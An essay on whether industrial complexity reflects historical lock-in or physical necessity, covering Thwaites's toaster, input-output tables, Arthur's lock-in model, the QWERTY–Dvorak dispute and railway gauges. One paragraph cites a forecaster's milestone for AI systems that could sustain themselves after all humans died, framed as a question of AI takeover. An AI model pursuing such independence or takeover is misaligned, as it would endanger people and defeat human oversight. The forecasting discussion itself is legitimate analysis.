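# Path dependence and lock-in as an explanation of industrial complexity

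## The question and how industrial complexity is measured

Industrial complexity is the number and interdependence of the mines, plants, machines and suppliers behind modern goods. One explanation is that much of this network is an accident of history, because people made early choices, sometimes by chance, that later cost too much to undo. A competing explanation is that physics, chemistry and the need for many distinct skills require most of what exists. An industrial base designed from scratch could be far simpler if the first explanation is right, but would need nearly as many different things as industry uses now if the second is.

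### A toaster from raw materials

A product's supply web consists of all the materials, parts, machines and processes needed, directly or indirectly, to make it. Even a cheap toaster has a large supply web. In 2008 Thomas Thwaites, a design student in London, decided to build a toaster starting from rocks. *The Toaster Project* (Thwaites, 2011) describes how he dismantled the cheapest model on sale, which cost £3.94. He counted 157 parts, or 404 with every component broken down into its smallest discrete pieces. Grouping materials that looked alike, he counted at least 38, and he estimated that a chemist would find more than a hundred.

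A steel part can be traced back to iron, then to ore, then to a mine. In *Becoming a goat to avoid existential dread (with Thomas Thwaites)* (Greenberg, 2024), Thwaites describes going through those steps himself to make a toaster. He fetched a suitcase of ore from an old mine on the Welsh border and fed it with charcoal into a furnace built from a chimney pot, using a leaf blower for bellows. After 15 hours he had a lump of metal that shattered under the hammer. He finished the job in his mother's microwave, which gave him coin-sized pieces of workable iron. He could not make spring steel, so his toaster does not pop up. For copper, he used old phone chargers to plate metal out of polluted mine water, then rolled it into wire on a jeweller's machines.

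He had not made the leaf blower, the microwave oven, the chargers or the rolling machines. Each has its own supply web, which again includes steel, copper and plastic. A supply web therefore has loops as well as branches. For example, steelworks need machines that are themselves made with steel.

### Variety, volume and depth

"Complex" can refer to at least three properties of a web. Variety is the number of distinct materials, parts and processes in it. Volume is the amount of material, energy, capital or labour it uses per unit of output. Depth is the number of production steps between raw material and finished product.

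Thwaites replaced the shop toaster's hundred or so materials with five: steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel. His toaster took nine months to make and cost £1,187.54, about 300 times the shop price. The comparison is rough because he made only one toaster, while the factory makes a great many, and because his was worse. In his TED talk, *How I built a toaster*, Thwaites said it toasted for about five seconds before the element melted.

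A change in design can affect variety, volume and depth differently. Suppose a firm makes a bracket from one kilogram of stainless steel, which contains iron, chromium and nickel, and then switches to three kilograms of plain steel to allow for rust. Counting only metals, variety falls from three to one and volume triples. Depth stays the same if each metal passes through a mine, a smelter and a workshop. A better furnace may do the opposite, lowering volume by burning half the fuel per tonne of iron but raising variety by needing a heat exchanger that the old furnace lacked.

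### What an input-output table measures

Most numbers about supply webs come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other per unit of its own output. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. Horowitz and Planting (2006), in *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. Input-Output Accounts*, compare the central table to a set of recipes: so many dollars of flour, eggs and yeast for the output of the bakery industry. An economy with two industries is enough to show the calculation. Let the recipes be these:

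| Bought per $1 of output | Steel industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Machines | $0.10 | $0.20 |

Customers outside the two industries want $60 of machines and no steel. How much must each industry make? Write s for the output of steel and m for the output of machines. Each output has to cover what both industries use, plus what the customers take:

s = 0.2s + 0.4m

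m = 0.1s + 0.2m + 60

The first equation gives s = 0.5m. Substituting that into the second gives 0.75m = 60, so m = 80 and s = 40. Economists write both equations together as x = Ax + d, where x is the list of outputs, A is the table of recipes and d is final demand. The general solution is x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix, and a computer can find it for hundreds of industries.

The answer includes the whole chain of indirect purchases. Making the $60 of machines directly requires $24 of steel and $12 of further machines. Making those requires another $9.60 of steel and $4.80 of machines, and so on, with each round 40 per cent as large as the one before. The totals come to $40 of steel and $80 of machines, including the original $60.

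Suppose the two industries are merged into one called "metal goods". It produces $120 of output and uses $60 of that itself, so it needs 50 cents of metal goods per dollar of output. Solving x = 0.5x + 60 gives x = 120, the same total as before. The table now has half as many industries, although nothing in any factory has changed. The table also records the volume of inputs but almost nothing about their variety, so the $0.40 entry for steel would stay the same if the machine makers replaced ten grades of steel with one at the same total cost.

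Real tables behave in the same way. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes the same economy at 15, 71, 138 and 402 industries. Its tables had 85 industries for 1958, 367 for 1963 and 537 for 1977. Horowitz and Planting attribute the growth to users who asked for more detail and to economic censuses that covered more industries. The sixfold increase is therefore not evidence that American industry became six times as complex. The count is also unreliable for comparing countries. *Deciphering the global production network from cross-border firm transactions* (O'Clery, Radcliffe-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives about 400 industries for the American table and 105 for the British one.

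The method has a good record of projecting volume. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The method assumes fixed proportions, so that 50 per cent more output takes 50 per cent more of every input. That assumption is tolerable for a national steel industry but unusable for one person working with makeshift equipment.

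The failure to capture variety matters most where an input is cheap and indispensable. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) uses a 398-sector table to estimate that a fully automated American economy could double in about a year. A reader objected that advanced computer chips might limit growth. The author doubted this because chipmaking needs only a small fraction of the physical capital, but conceded that a larger sector could hide such a bottleneck. An industry's share of the capital measures volume, and nothing in the table measures whether the economy can do without that industry.

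Economists have also used the tables to estimate depth. *Measuring the Upstreamness of Production and Trade Flows* (Antràs, Chor and colleagues, 2012) calculates an industry's average distance from final use. *Production Staging* (Fally, 2012) estimates the average number of production stages and finds, contrary to common belief, that American production became less fragmented over about fifty years. Much of the fall came from economic activity shifting towards industries close to the final customer, so it is weak evidence that any particular product became simpler to make.

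### Counting products instead of industries

A few researchers have tried to count products directly. In *AI-Generated Production Networks*, Fetzer, Lambert and colleagues used AI models to judge which of more than 5,000 products are inputs to which others. In *Mapping hierarchical input networks*, Persenda and Rius (2026) took the part of that network that leads to a car and removed the indirect links. For example, they removed the link from iron to car when the iron first becomes a tube and then part of a motor. This left 152 product groups, including the car, and 333 direct links. The average distance between groups is about ten links.

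That depth figure depends heavily on the filter. Before Persenda and Rius applied it, the same 152 groups had 2,765 links and an average distance of under three. The filtered network also contains some odd rankings, such as placing carriages for disabled persons at a later stage of production than the car. The variety figure is more stable but certainly too low, because Persenda and Rius leave out capital goods, such as the presses and rolling mills, and use broad customs categories, one of which covers every kind of integrated circuit.

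O'Clery and colleagues used a billion sales between firms in different countries to infer the inputs of over 1,200 products. They compared the share of a product's makers that buy an input with the share of all firms that buy it. If 60 per cent of washing-machine makers buy aluminium panels and only 5 per cent of all firms do, the ratio is 12 and the panels count as an important input. If cardboard boxes are equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and they are excluded. This method picks up tools and machinery as well as ingredients, but by design it leaves out what nearly every factory needs. The product lists in both networks also come from a trade classification, so the choice of categories still limits the count. The networks are better for comparing a car with a bicycle under one classification than for counting how many different things a car needs.

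### Why a web might be large

A product's supply web may be large because the physics of the product requires it, because a large web is cheaper, or because of how the web developed historically. All three reasons partly explain the size of the toaster's supply web.

A heating element must resist electric current strongly and survive great heat. Few materials do both, but there is some choice among them. Most toaster makers use Nichrome, an alloy of nickel and chromium. Thwaites used Constantan, an alloy of copper and nickel, because extracting chromium creates a toxic by-product and he needed copper anyway.

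Cost explains why factories make plug pins from brass, which is copper with some zinc, although Thwaites managed without the zinc. Brass is harder than copper and easier to machine, so a manufacturer with a zinc supplier saves money by using the extra metal. Cost also explains why some people have very narrow skills. Jan Cilliers, the professor of mineral processing who advised Thwaites, had made a career of modelling the bubbles that lift metal particles out of powdered ore. Bubbles of the right size recover slightly more metal, and at the scale of a modern mine the extra metal pays for a specialist.

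The wires in the cable have brown, blue and green-and-yellow sheaths. An electrician has to be able to tell them apart, but other colours would have worked, and history determined which were used. This choice added no variety, since another set of colours would need just as many pigments.

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including chance ones, so that present costs and tastes are not enough to explain it. Lock-in occurs when users stay with one technology because switching costs more than any of them would gain. According to the economic historian Douglas Puffert, lock-in is more likely when equipment lasts a long time, its parts have to fit one another, and each user benefits when others make the same choice. Economists have a formal model of how this can happen, and its most disputed example is the QWERTY keyboard.

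History and cost are hard to separate for someone who already owns the plants. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, critics of many claims about path dependence, argue that an apparently inferior technology is efficient if replacing it would cost more than the replacement would gain. This is a reasonable argument about owners, but a designer with no plants has no switching costs. History explains complexity to the extent that such a designer would choose something simpler than what the owners keep.

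A change in prices can make a simpler web the better one even when there is no historical accident to undo. If labour became nearly free, for example, people would drop processes that exist only to save it. History also has effects that no designer could undo. Cilliers told Thwaites that nobody could repeat the Iron Age in the same way, because earlier generations had used up the rich ores near the surface.

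### Starting from a clean sheet

People who think about advanced AI have a reason to ask how much of the industrial web is necessary, because an AI that could do without people would have to run that web or replace it. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed watching for a milestone: a population of AI systems that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. With hardware like today's, its robots would have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips and build and repair power stations. The milestone matters to Cotra's question of whether AI could take over the world, because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. How soon they could reach it is disputed, and the estimates in Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* range from nearly imminent to possibly never. The answer depends partly on how many different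 things such a population would have to make.

A clean-sheet design is one that doesn't have to fit existing plants, standards or products. Estimates of what it would save often conflate three different comparisons.

The narrowest version keeps today's products and makes them in better plants. The toaster stays the same, but every steelworks and wire mill that supplies its materials performs at least as well as the best now operating. The savings are mainly in volume. Since the list of parts does not change, variety falls only where a better process needs fewer inputs.

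In a wider comparison, the functions stay the same but the products can change. People still get toast, perhaps from a grill they already own. A designer can remove whole materials from the list, as Thwaites did with chromium. The difficulty is judging whether the substitute does the same job.

The widest comparison drops functions that exist only to serve humans, such as making toast. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* combines part of this comparison with part of the narrowest one by removing the capital and services that exist only to accommodate human workers and closing the productivity gap between average plants and the best. Both changes speed up growth in the model, but they are different kinds of saving, and faster growth is not a measure of how many processes remain.

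In the widest comparison, an economy without consumers could produce much less, since Binder puts consumption at about four-fifths of what the American economy produces. Its list of materials would shrink by a much smaller share, because industry would still need steel, copper, nickel and plastic for its machines even if it stopped making toasters. Some branches would be easier to remove than others. O'Clery and colleagues find that the supply chains of textiles are largely separate from the rest of manufacturing, whereas those of food are closely linked to chemicals, which an economy of robots would still need.

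## The QWERTY keyboard and the theory of lock-in

The standard typewriter keyboard takes the name QWERTY from the first six letters of its top row. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) argued that the typewriter industry settled on this layout too early and then could not abandon it. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied that there is virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its rival, the Dvorak layout.

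### David's account

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Each key swung a metal type-bar up against the underside of the paper. Bars struck in quick succession tended to jam, and the typist could not see the jams because the printing point lay beneath the carriage. Sholes began with the keys in alphabetical order and spent about six years rearranging them to reduce the jams. The arms maker E. Remington and Sons took over production in 1873, and its mechanics made the last few changes to the layout. One change completed a top row containing all the letters of TYPE WRITER, so that a salesman could type the name quickly.

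QWERTY was far from secure at the start of the 1880s. A typewriter with the layout cost $125, and there were not many more than 5,000 in the United States. Rival inventors built typewriters without type-bars, which let them put the keys anywhere. The Hammond and the Blickensderfer came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held DHIATENSOR, ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of such machines began to offer QWERTY as an option, and it became the standard just as the mechanical reason for it was disappearing.

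David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s on the Remington keyboard. Touch typists memorize the layout, so a machine is worth little to an office unless it matches what the available typists know. David calls this technical interrelatedness. It led to economies of scale across the whole system, because as more offices bought QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn the layout, which in turn gave offices more reason to buy the machines. The investment in skill was also nearly irreversible. Rearranging the keys on a machine was becoming cheaper while retraining typists was becoming more expensive, so manufacturers fitted the machines to the typists.

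Individual employers had little reason to break the pattern, since a typist retrained at the firm's expense could take the skill to another job. David concluded that competition had driven the industry to standardise on "the wrong system". He based this judgement on a layout that August Dvorak, a professor of education, and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. Time magazine said the layout was meant to give both hands equal work and keep the fingers out of each other's way. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that faster typing on the Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

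### Arthur's model

David drew on a mathematical model of increasing returns to adoption by Brian Arthur, also then at Stanford. Under increasing returns, a technology becomes more worth choosing the more people have already chosen it. The gain may come from compatibility, as with typists and typewriters, or from experience, as with supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once actual designs had spent time in the air. As the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* recounts, Alfred Marshall had speculated in 1890 that such a market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but theory could not predict which firm that would be.

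Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, got round the difficulty by treating the order in which people choose as random. Two technologies, A and B, compete. People arrive one at a time, take whichever pays them more at that moment, and keep it. Half of them, the R users, start with a preference for A, and the S users start with a preference for B. Each payoff is a base value plus a constant times the number of earlier adopters. If a people have already chosen A and b have chosen B, the payoffs might be:

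| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R user | 3 + 0.1a | 1 + 0.1b |
| S user | 1 + 0.1a | 3 + 0.1b |

An S user initially prefers B but will choose A if 1 + 0.1a > 3 + 0.1b. Rearranging gives 0.1(a − b) > 2, or a − b > 20. In general, A's lead must exceed the difference between the S user's two base values divided by the gain per adopter. By the same reasoning, an R user will choose B once it leads by more than 20 adopters.

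Until the lead reaches a boundary, each type of user follows its own preference, so each arrival is equally likely to move A's lead over B up or down by one. A random walk like this is certain to reach one of the two boundaries eventually. Once A's lead reaches 21, both types choose A, and B never gets another user.

If the lead is now L, the next adoption will change it to L + 1 or L − 1. The average of the squares of these two values is L² + 1, so the square of the lead grows by one per adoption on average. The contest ends when the square reaches 21², or 441, so it lasts 441 adoptions on average.

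A stronger preference on one side changes the odds, but knowing every preference and payoff is still not enough to predict the winner. Suppose R users care twice as much, with a gap of 4 between their base values. B now needs a lead of 41 to win them over, while A still needs only 21 to win over the S users. Because the walk is fair, A's final lead must average zero, counting a lead for B as negative. If A's chance of winning is p, then 21p = 41(1 − p), so p is about 66 per cent.

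The model also explains why a small subsidy stops working as A's lead grows. When the lead reaches 21, an S user gains only 0.1 by choosing A over B, so any subsidy above 0.1 would make him choose B. After another thousand adoptions, the lead is 1,021 and the subsidy would have to exceed 100.

Lock-in requires increasing returns. If earlier adoptions don't affect the payoff, users choose the technology they prefer and the market splits evenly. If each adoption lowers the payoff, later users tend to choose whichever technology has fewer adopters, and both survive. Arthur's example of falling returns is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out.

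Whether lock-in occurs, and how long it takes, depends on the model's parameters. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, ran the model with 10,000 users, a preference gap of 0.6 and a gain of 0.01 per adopter, which puts the threshold at 60. They report lock-in in every case, though not always within the run. When they halved the gain, lock-in often failed to occur among 10,000 users. This is consistent with the rule of squares, which predicts that the average wait rises from 61², or about 3,700 adoptions, to 121², or about 14,600.

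They then assumed that people ignore a lead smaller than 5 per cent of the market, and lock-in disappeared in nine runs out of ten. A lead of 61 is more than 5 per cent of the market only while fewer than 1,220 people have chosen, and a fair random walk has typically moved only about 35 from zero by then. Lock-in is therefore certain only if users respond to very small differences in popularity.

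### When the worse technology wins

In the symmetrical example neither technology is better, so chance picks the winner but the result is not a mistake. To show how a market could choose badly, Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gave a second example, in which all users are alike. Part of his payoff table runs as follows:

| Previous adopters of the technology | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
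|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first user takes A because it offers a payoff of 10, against 4 from B. Each adoption makes A more attractive to the next user. After a hundred adoptions, a newcomer gets 20 from A and would get 4 from B, but would have got 34 from B if the first hundred users had chosen it. Chance plays no part, because the users are identical and the order in which they choose makes no difference. They settle on the technology that is worse in the long run because each considers only the payoff at the time of choosing.

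Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, object that the example leaves out owners and foresight. Suppose a company holds the patent on B and pays early users enough to make B worth 10 to each of them. The first user needs 6, the second 5.7 and the twentieth 0.3, for a total of 63. After that, users will choose B without being paid, as long as A has not gained any users in the meantime. A hundred users would together be 390 better off with B than with A, which leaves the company ample room to recover its 63. The owner of A can also offer inducements, but has less to gain and so can offer less.

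Users may also look ahead. If payoffs depend on the final number of users, B is better for everyone once there are more than 30, and a first user who expects a hundred others has good reason to start with B. If each user's payoff is fixed when he joins, B needs a larger market before its total payoff exceeds A's. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, put the figure at 50, though adding up the payoffs one user at a time gives 61. But Arthur found that expectations can also make lock-in more likely, since people who expect A to win have a reason to choose it.

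Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that B loses in the table only because it starts worse and improves faster. An extra user should add about as much value to either of two rival standards, so the better standard is ahead from the first user onwards. This is a good objection to the table as a model of standards that start together, but it has less force against David's story. Dvorak's layout arrived almost sixty years after QWERTY, and a later standard can lose to one that already has many more users, even if it would be better with the same number of users.

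Economists have applied the same reasoning to cars, nuclear reactors and video recorders. Liebowitz and Margolis use the video recorder as evidence against the theory. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette, which held more tape and could record a whole film or football match. VHS outsold Betamax in the United States within months of its 1977 launch there, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. An early lead need not be decisive when the challenger's owner will fight for it and users can see its advantage. Arthur's logic still holds, but only under certain conditions. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, similarly credits Arthur's paper with making the claim that markets choose the best technology conditional.

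### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis think people accept claims about lock-in too easily because the term "path dependence" covers three different situations. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A factory owner may rightly pick a power system knowing that it will bind the plant for decades. In second-degree path dependence, people choose sensibly given what they know and later learn that another path would have been better. They regret the choice, but they could not have known to avoid it at the time.

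Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error in which people take or keep to a worse path even though they know, or could know, about a better one and have a feasible way to reach it. Only this form conflicts with the standard economic view that markets make good use of what people know. David's claim about QWERTY belongs here because, if retraining really paid for itself in ten working days, offices were passing up a large and visible gain.

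David rejected this classification in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, arguing that it was of limited use to historians and misleading about policy. It is also a poor guide to what a clean-sheet design could save, because the designer can drop a bad layout whether or not its faults were foreseeable.

### Is the Dvorak keyboard faster?

The ten-day figure comes from a 1944 Navy trial. In *Typing Errors* (1996), a *Reason* magazine article, Liebowitz and Margolis say they asked the Navy's library, the Library of Congress and the National Archives for the report without success. They eventually found a copy at Dvorak International, in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse.

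The Navy's trial retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak keyboard for two hours a day. After 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75 per cent. A second group of 18 typists, who started at 29 words a minute, took further training on QWERTY and improved by 28 per cent. The report does not explain how the Navy chose either group, and it gives intelligence and dexterity test results only for the Dvorak typists. Their scores were good enough that their low starting speed seems to reflect a lack of practice, so they might have improved a great deal on any keyboard.

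The trial also measured the two groups differently. For Dvorak it compared the first test with the last. For QWERTY it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which counted some of the early improvement as part of the starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the higher starting speed alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Correcting for it would raise the gain to roughly 50 per cent, still below the Dvorak group's 75 per cent, but the comparison between the groups was unreliable in any case. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, reported that Dvorak had conducted the trial himself. Dvorak owned the patent on the keyboard and was then the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies.

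Strong ran a test for the US government's General Services Administration in 1956. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak and needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speeds. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. His design was better than the Navy's because both groups trained in parallel, but it tested only twenty people and compared career QWERTY typists with typists who had used Dvorak for a few weeks. The test shows whether retraining experienced typists is worthwhile for an employer, but it is much weaker evidence about which layout would suit a beginner.

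Later trials gave similar retraining times. In 1973, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6 per cent faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of practice. At Oregon State University in 1978, typists reached up to 97.6 per cent of their old speed after 100 hours. Neither trial included a QWERTY group with the same extra practice. Studies of hand and finger movements estimated Dvorak's advantage at 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent.

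These figures are enough to explain why few people switch. If Dvorak is 5 per cent faster and learning it takes 100 hours, a typist has to type for about 2,100 hours to recover that time. That is a year of full-time typing, or nearly six years at an hour a day. Even if Dvorak is slightly better, typists can therefore reasonably stay with QWERTY. The claim that QWERTY is dramatically worse does not hold up. *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009) still calls the use of QWERTY on computers suboptimal, which may be true if the loss is a few per cent.

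### The early rivals

Dvorak's keyboard came too late to explain why QWERTY beat the layouts of the 1880s. Popular histories credit QWERTY's success to a contest in Cincinnati on 25 July 1888, in which Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, happened to use a Remington. He defeated Louis Taub, who hunted for the keys on a Caligraph, which had a different layout.

Liebowitz and Margolis searched the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many typing contests and several manufacturers claiming the speed record. A week after Cincinnati, McGurrin won in New York with 95.8 words a minute, but May Orr reached 95.2 and M. Grant 93.8. In February 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, and George McBride, who was with him, reached 129 blindfolded. McGurrin was clearly not the only touch typist, and one lucky contest did not decide which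 keyboard became the standard.

Liebowitz and Margolis infer that the other keyboards competed with QWERTY and could not surpass it. Osborne's speeds do not support the claim that they could not surpass it. If anything, the contests suggest that the leading layouts were about equally fast, although speeds from separate demonstrations are hard to compare. In Arthur's model, small events have the most influence over which technology wins when the competitors are nearly equal. The contests are evidence against a bad keyboard having won by a fluke, but they are consistent with one of several adequate keyboards having won partly by luck.

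There is better evidence that the market was still open to competition. Typewriter makers of the 1880s and 1890s sold mostly to offices that had no typists yet, so a rival could have trained beginners on its own layout. As late as 1923, manufacturers ran placement services that supplied typists to businesses. These firms sold the machines and could also profit from supplying trained typists, even if, as David had argued, employers would not pay for training.

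### David's reply

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to switch to a better keyboard, if one existed. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, called this test circular because it assumes that markets correct their failures, then treats the lack of a correction as proof that there was no failure. The most profitable keyboard for one firm, given the typists and machines around it, may also differ from the one that would have been best for everyone at the outset.

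David also asked why the burden of proof should fall only on those who doubt that markets reach the best outcome. In his view, a historian who claims path dependence has to show that several stable paths were once open, and that the people whose choices settled on one were not weighing the long-run consequences now at issue. To claim market failure, the historian must also show that the feedback behind the path dependence kept prices from guiding people to the best path. David held that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure, and that keyboards illustrate path dependence clearly but are not typical of how technology develops.

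The argument that QWERTY is efficient is circular if the only evidence is that nobody switched. But this objection does not restore the claim that the cost of retraining typists could be recovered in ten days, which depended on a measurement of typing speed. QWERTY still plausibly meets David's two conditions for path dependence, since other layouts were workable and Sholes was trying to stop jams. David's 1985 claim that the industry chose the wrong system also requires that a better keyboard existed, and there is little evidence that one did.

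### A good layout for a machine that jammed

In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), the economist Neil Kay examined how well QWERTY solved the jamming problem Sholes had faced. The type-bars of a Remington hung in a circular basket, and Kay confirmed on a machine from 1896 that neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. He listed the letters that sat side by side in the basket and counted how often each pair occurs in the roughly 135,000 words of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

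| Layout on the 1896 Remington | Neighbouring pairs in the novel | Roughly one in every |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | 14 words |

The layouts for other languages follow the same principle of giving neighbouring places in the type basket to letters that rarely occur together. English QWERTY puts Z between A and S in the basket, which would have been a poor choice for Italian, with words like *piazza* and *grazie*. The Italian layout has W there. In Manzoni's novel *I promessi sposi*, the affected letter pairs occur 3,375 times with the English arrangement and 3 times with the Italian one. German typewriters put Y in that position because Y is rare in German. Spanish is the exception, as Spanish typists got the English layout although Z is common in their language, perhaps because manufacturers thought the market too small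 for a special version.

Kay concludes that QWERTY succeeded on technical merit rather than by historical accident. He counted neighbouring letters rather than actual jams, and no document records why Sholes arranged the keys as he did. Some historians link the layout to the telegraph instead, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The QWERTY Keyboard Will Never Die*. Still, a difference of thirtyfold or more is hard to attribute to chance. The result refutes the idea that QWERTY was a bad design from the start, but it does not explain why people kept the layout after jams were no longer a problem, which is what David wanted to explain. Dvorak's poor score is irrelevant to computer keyboards, which have no type-bars.

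### Same parts, same suppliers

A QWERTY typewriter and a Dvorak typewriter contain the same keys, levers and type, made from the same metals by the same suppliers. The supply web therefore has the same variety and depth whichever layout wins. In the 1930s, converting one into the other by resoldering cost $5, and on a computer only the software has to change. If Dvorak is a few per cent faster, an office that uses it needs slightly fewer hours of typing to produce the same letters, which is a saving in volume.

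Lock-in can reduce variety. In Arthur's model, increasing returns leave one technology in use, while diminishing returns keep both, and an economy that uses both has to make parts for both. Lock-in enlarges a supply web only if the winning technology needs more materials, parts and processes than the losing one would have. The model's payoffs don't include the number of inputs, so the model gives no reason to expect the more complicated technology to win.

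## Railway gauge and mains frequency

Railways and electricity grids settled on different standards in different regions, whereas typists nearly everywhere ended up with one keyboard. Each region then had reason to keep its own standard, so this form of lock-in does add variety to a supply web. Railways differ in track gauge, the distance between the inner faces of a pair of rails. Grids differ in mains frequency, the number of cycles that alternating current completes each second, measured in hertz (Hz).

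### How Stephenson's gauge spread

The English engineer George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and was the first designed only for steam locomotives. He started with the 4-foot-8-inch gauge of the coal tramways near Newcastle where he had learned his trade, and added half an inch to give the wheels more room. Puffert (2001), in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, finds no sign that Stephenson considered which width would be best. His rivals for the contract wanted 5 feet 6 inches, and if they had won, most of the world's railways might now be wider.

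The Liverpool line became the model for others. Railways that joined it used the same gauge so that wagons could run on both, and Stephenson's pupils took the gauge to new regions. Some foreign builders bought British locomotives and laid track to fit them. By the end of the 1830s, Belgium, France, Austria and several German and Italian states had adopted the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches (1,435 mm). More than half of the world's railway routes use it today.

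Other engineers chose different gauges for technical reasons. In the mid-1830s some locomotive builders found that the space between the wheels limited the power of their engines, and some civil engineers expected a wider track to give a faster and steadier ride. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built Britain's Great Western Railway with a gauge of 7 feet. The Netherlands chose 1,945 mm, Spain 1,672 mm, the German state of Baden 1,600 mm and Russia 1,524 mm. Lotysz recounts in *Choosing a standard* that the American consultant on the line from Moscow to St Petersburg advised that it did not need to match other railways. Russia did not choose its gauge to keep out invaders, despite a common belief that it did.

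By the 1860s, better locomotives had removed most of the advantage of a broad gauge. They had also made narrow gauges practical, and these suited mountains because narrow track can follow tight curves and needs fewer tunnels and bridges. Railways have therefore worked with gauges from about 3 to 7 feet. Most engineers would now choose a gauge a little wider than Stephenson's, but they expect only a small gain from it.

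In North America, early builders copied the Liverpool line only loosely. Four gauges appeared between 1830 and 1832, all within 3½ inches of one another, and three wider ones followed. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (Puffert, 2000) describes how a single purchase could determine a region's gauge. The promoters of one Ohio railway bought a locomotive left over from a cancelled order in New Jersey, reportedly because they liked its whistle, and built their track to its gauge of 4 feet 10 inches. Later lines connected to theirs, and the gauge spread across most of the state. Most of the first lines in the South used Stephenson's gauge, but the one that grew into a network, starting from Charleston, used a gauge of 5 feet.

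A railway's choice of gauge depends mainly on its neighbours' gauges, whereas a user's choice in Arthur's model depends on the total number of adopters. Puffert simulated this on a grid, where each railway chose a gauge based on its own preference and the gauges next to it. The simulation typically produced a patchwork of single-gauge regions whose boundaries depended on which lines came first. The real map was similar. By the mid-1860s the eastern half of the continent had nine gauge regions, and a train could reach on average only about 18 per cent of the network without meeting a different gauge.

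### What a break of gauge costs

In the 1850s a break of gauge delayed freight by a full day while labourers moved it from one train to another, and railways kept idle wagons on both sides to receive it. By the 1870s many had switched to exchanging bogies, the wheeled frames under each end of a wagon. A steam hoist lifted the wagon while workers rolled out one set of bogies and put in another. Gross (2019) reports in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* that this required hoists, sidings, extra clerks and yards full of spare bogies of both gauges. Changing one wagon took a few minutes, but a whole train could take far longer. Wagons on mismatched bogies damaged the track and had to run slowly to avoid tipping over on curves.

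In a 1988 article on the history of electricity supply, the economists Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn called such arrangements gateway technologies, meaning devices or conventions that join incompatible systems so they can work as parts of a larger one. Railways tried several besides the hoist. Some laid a third rail so that trains of two gauges could share a line. In Ohio, wheels with extra-wide treads could run on both 4 feet 8½ inches and 4 feet 10 inches, but the wagons swayed and damaged the track. From 1869 Canada's Grand Trunk Railway tested wheels that slid along their axles, but these also worked badly.

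A gateway makes agreeing on one standard less urgent. But its running cost rises with traffic, while the cost of converting a given length of track does not, so conversion becomes more attractive as trade between regions grows. The Netherlands converted in the 1850s because it was losing trade to Belgium. Spain and Russia exchanged little rail traffic with the rest of Europe until their networks had become large and expensive to change.

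### The conversion of the American South

By the 1880s nearly all American railways outside the South used standard gauge, while most Southern lines still used 5 feet. A line in the middle of the region that changed alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours, so the main Southern railways agreed to change together. They stopped their trains on the evening of 30 May 1886, and over the next 36 hours their crews pulled up spikes, moved one rail three inches inwards and spiked it down again along 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the standard for trains to run on both. Workshops altered locomotives and wagons for months before and after the change.

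Gross puts the total cost at no less than $1.2 million, or about $31 million in today's money. Puffert's figure of about $150 a mile for track and equipment implies nearly $2 million. Either sum was small compared with the cost of the breaks of gauge. One railway spent about 1.6 times the direct yearly cost of its breaks, so it could recover the money in under two years.

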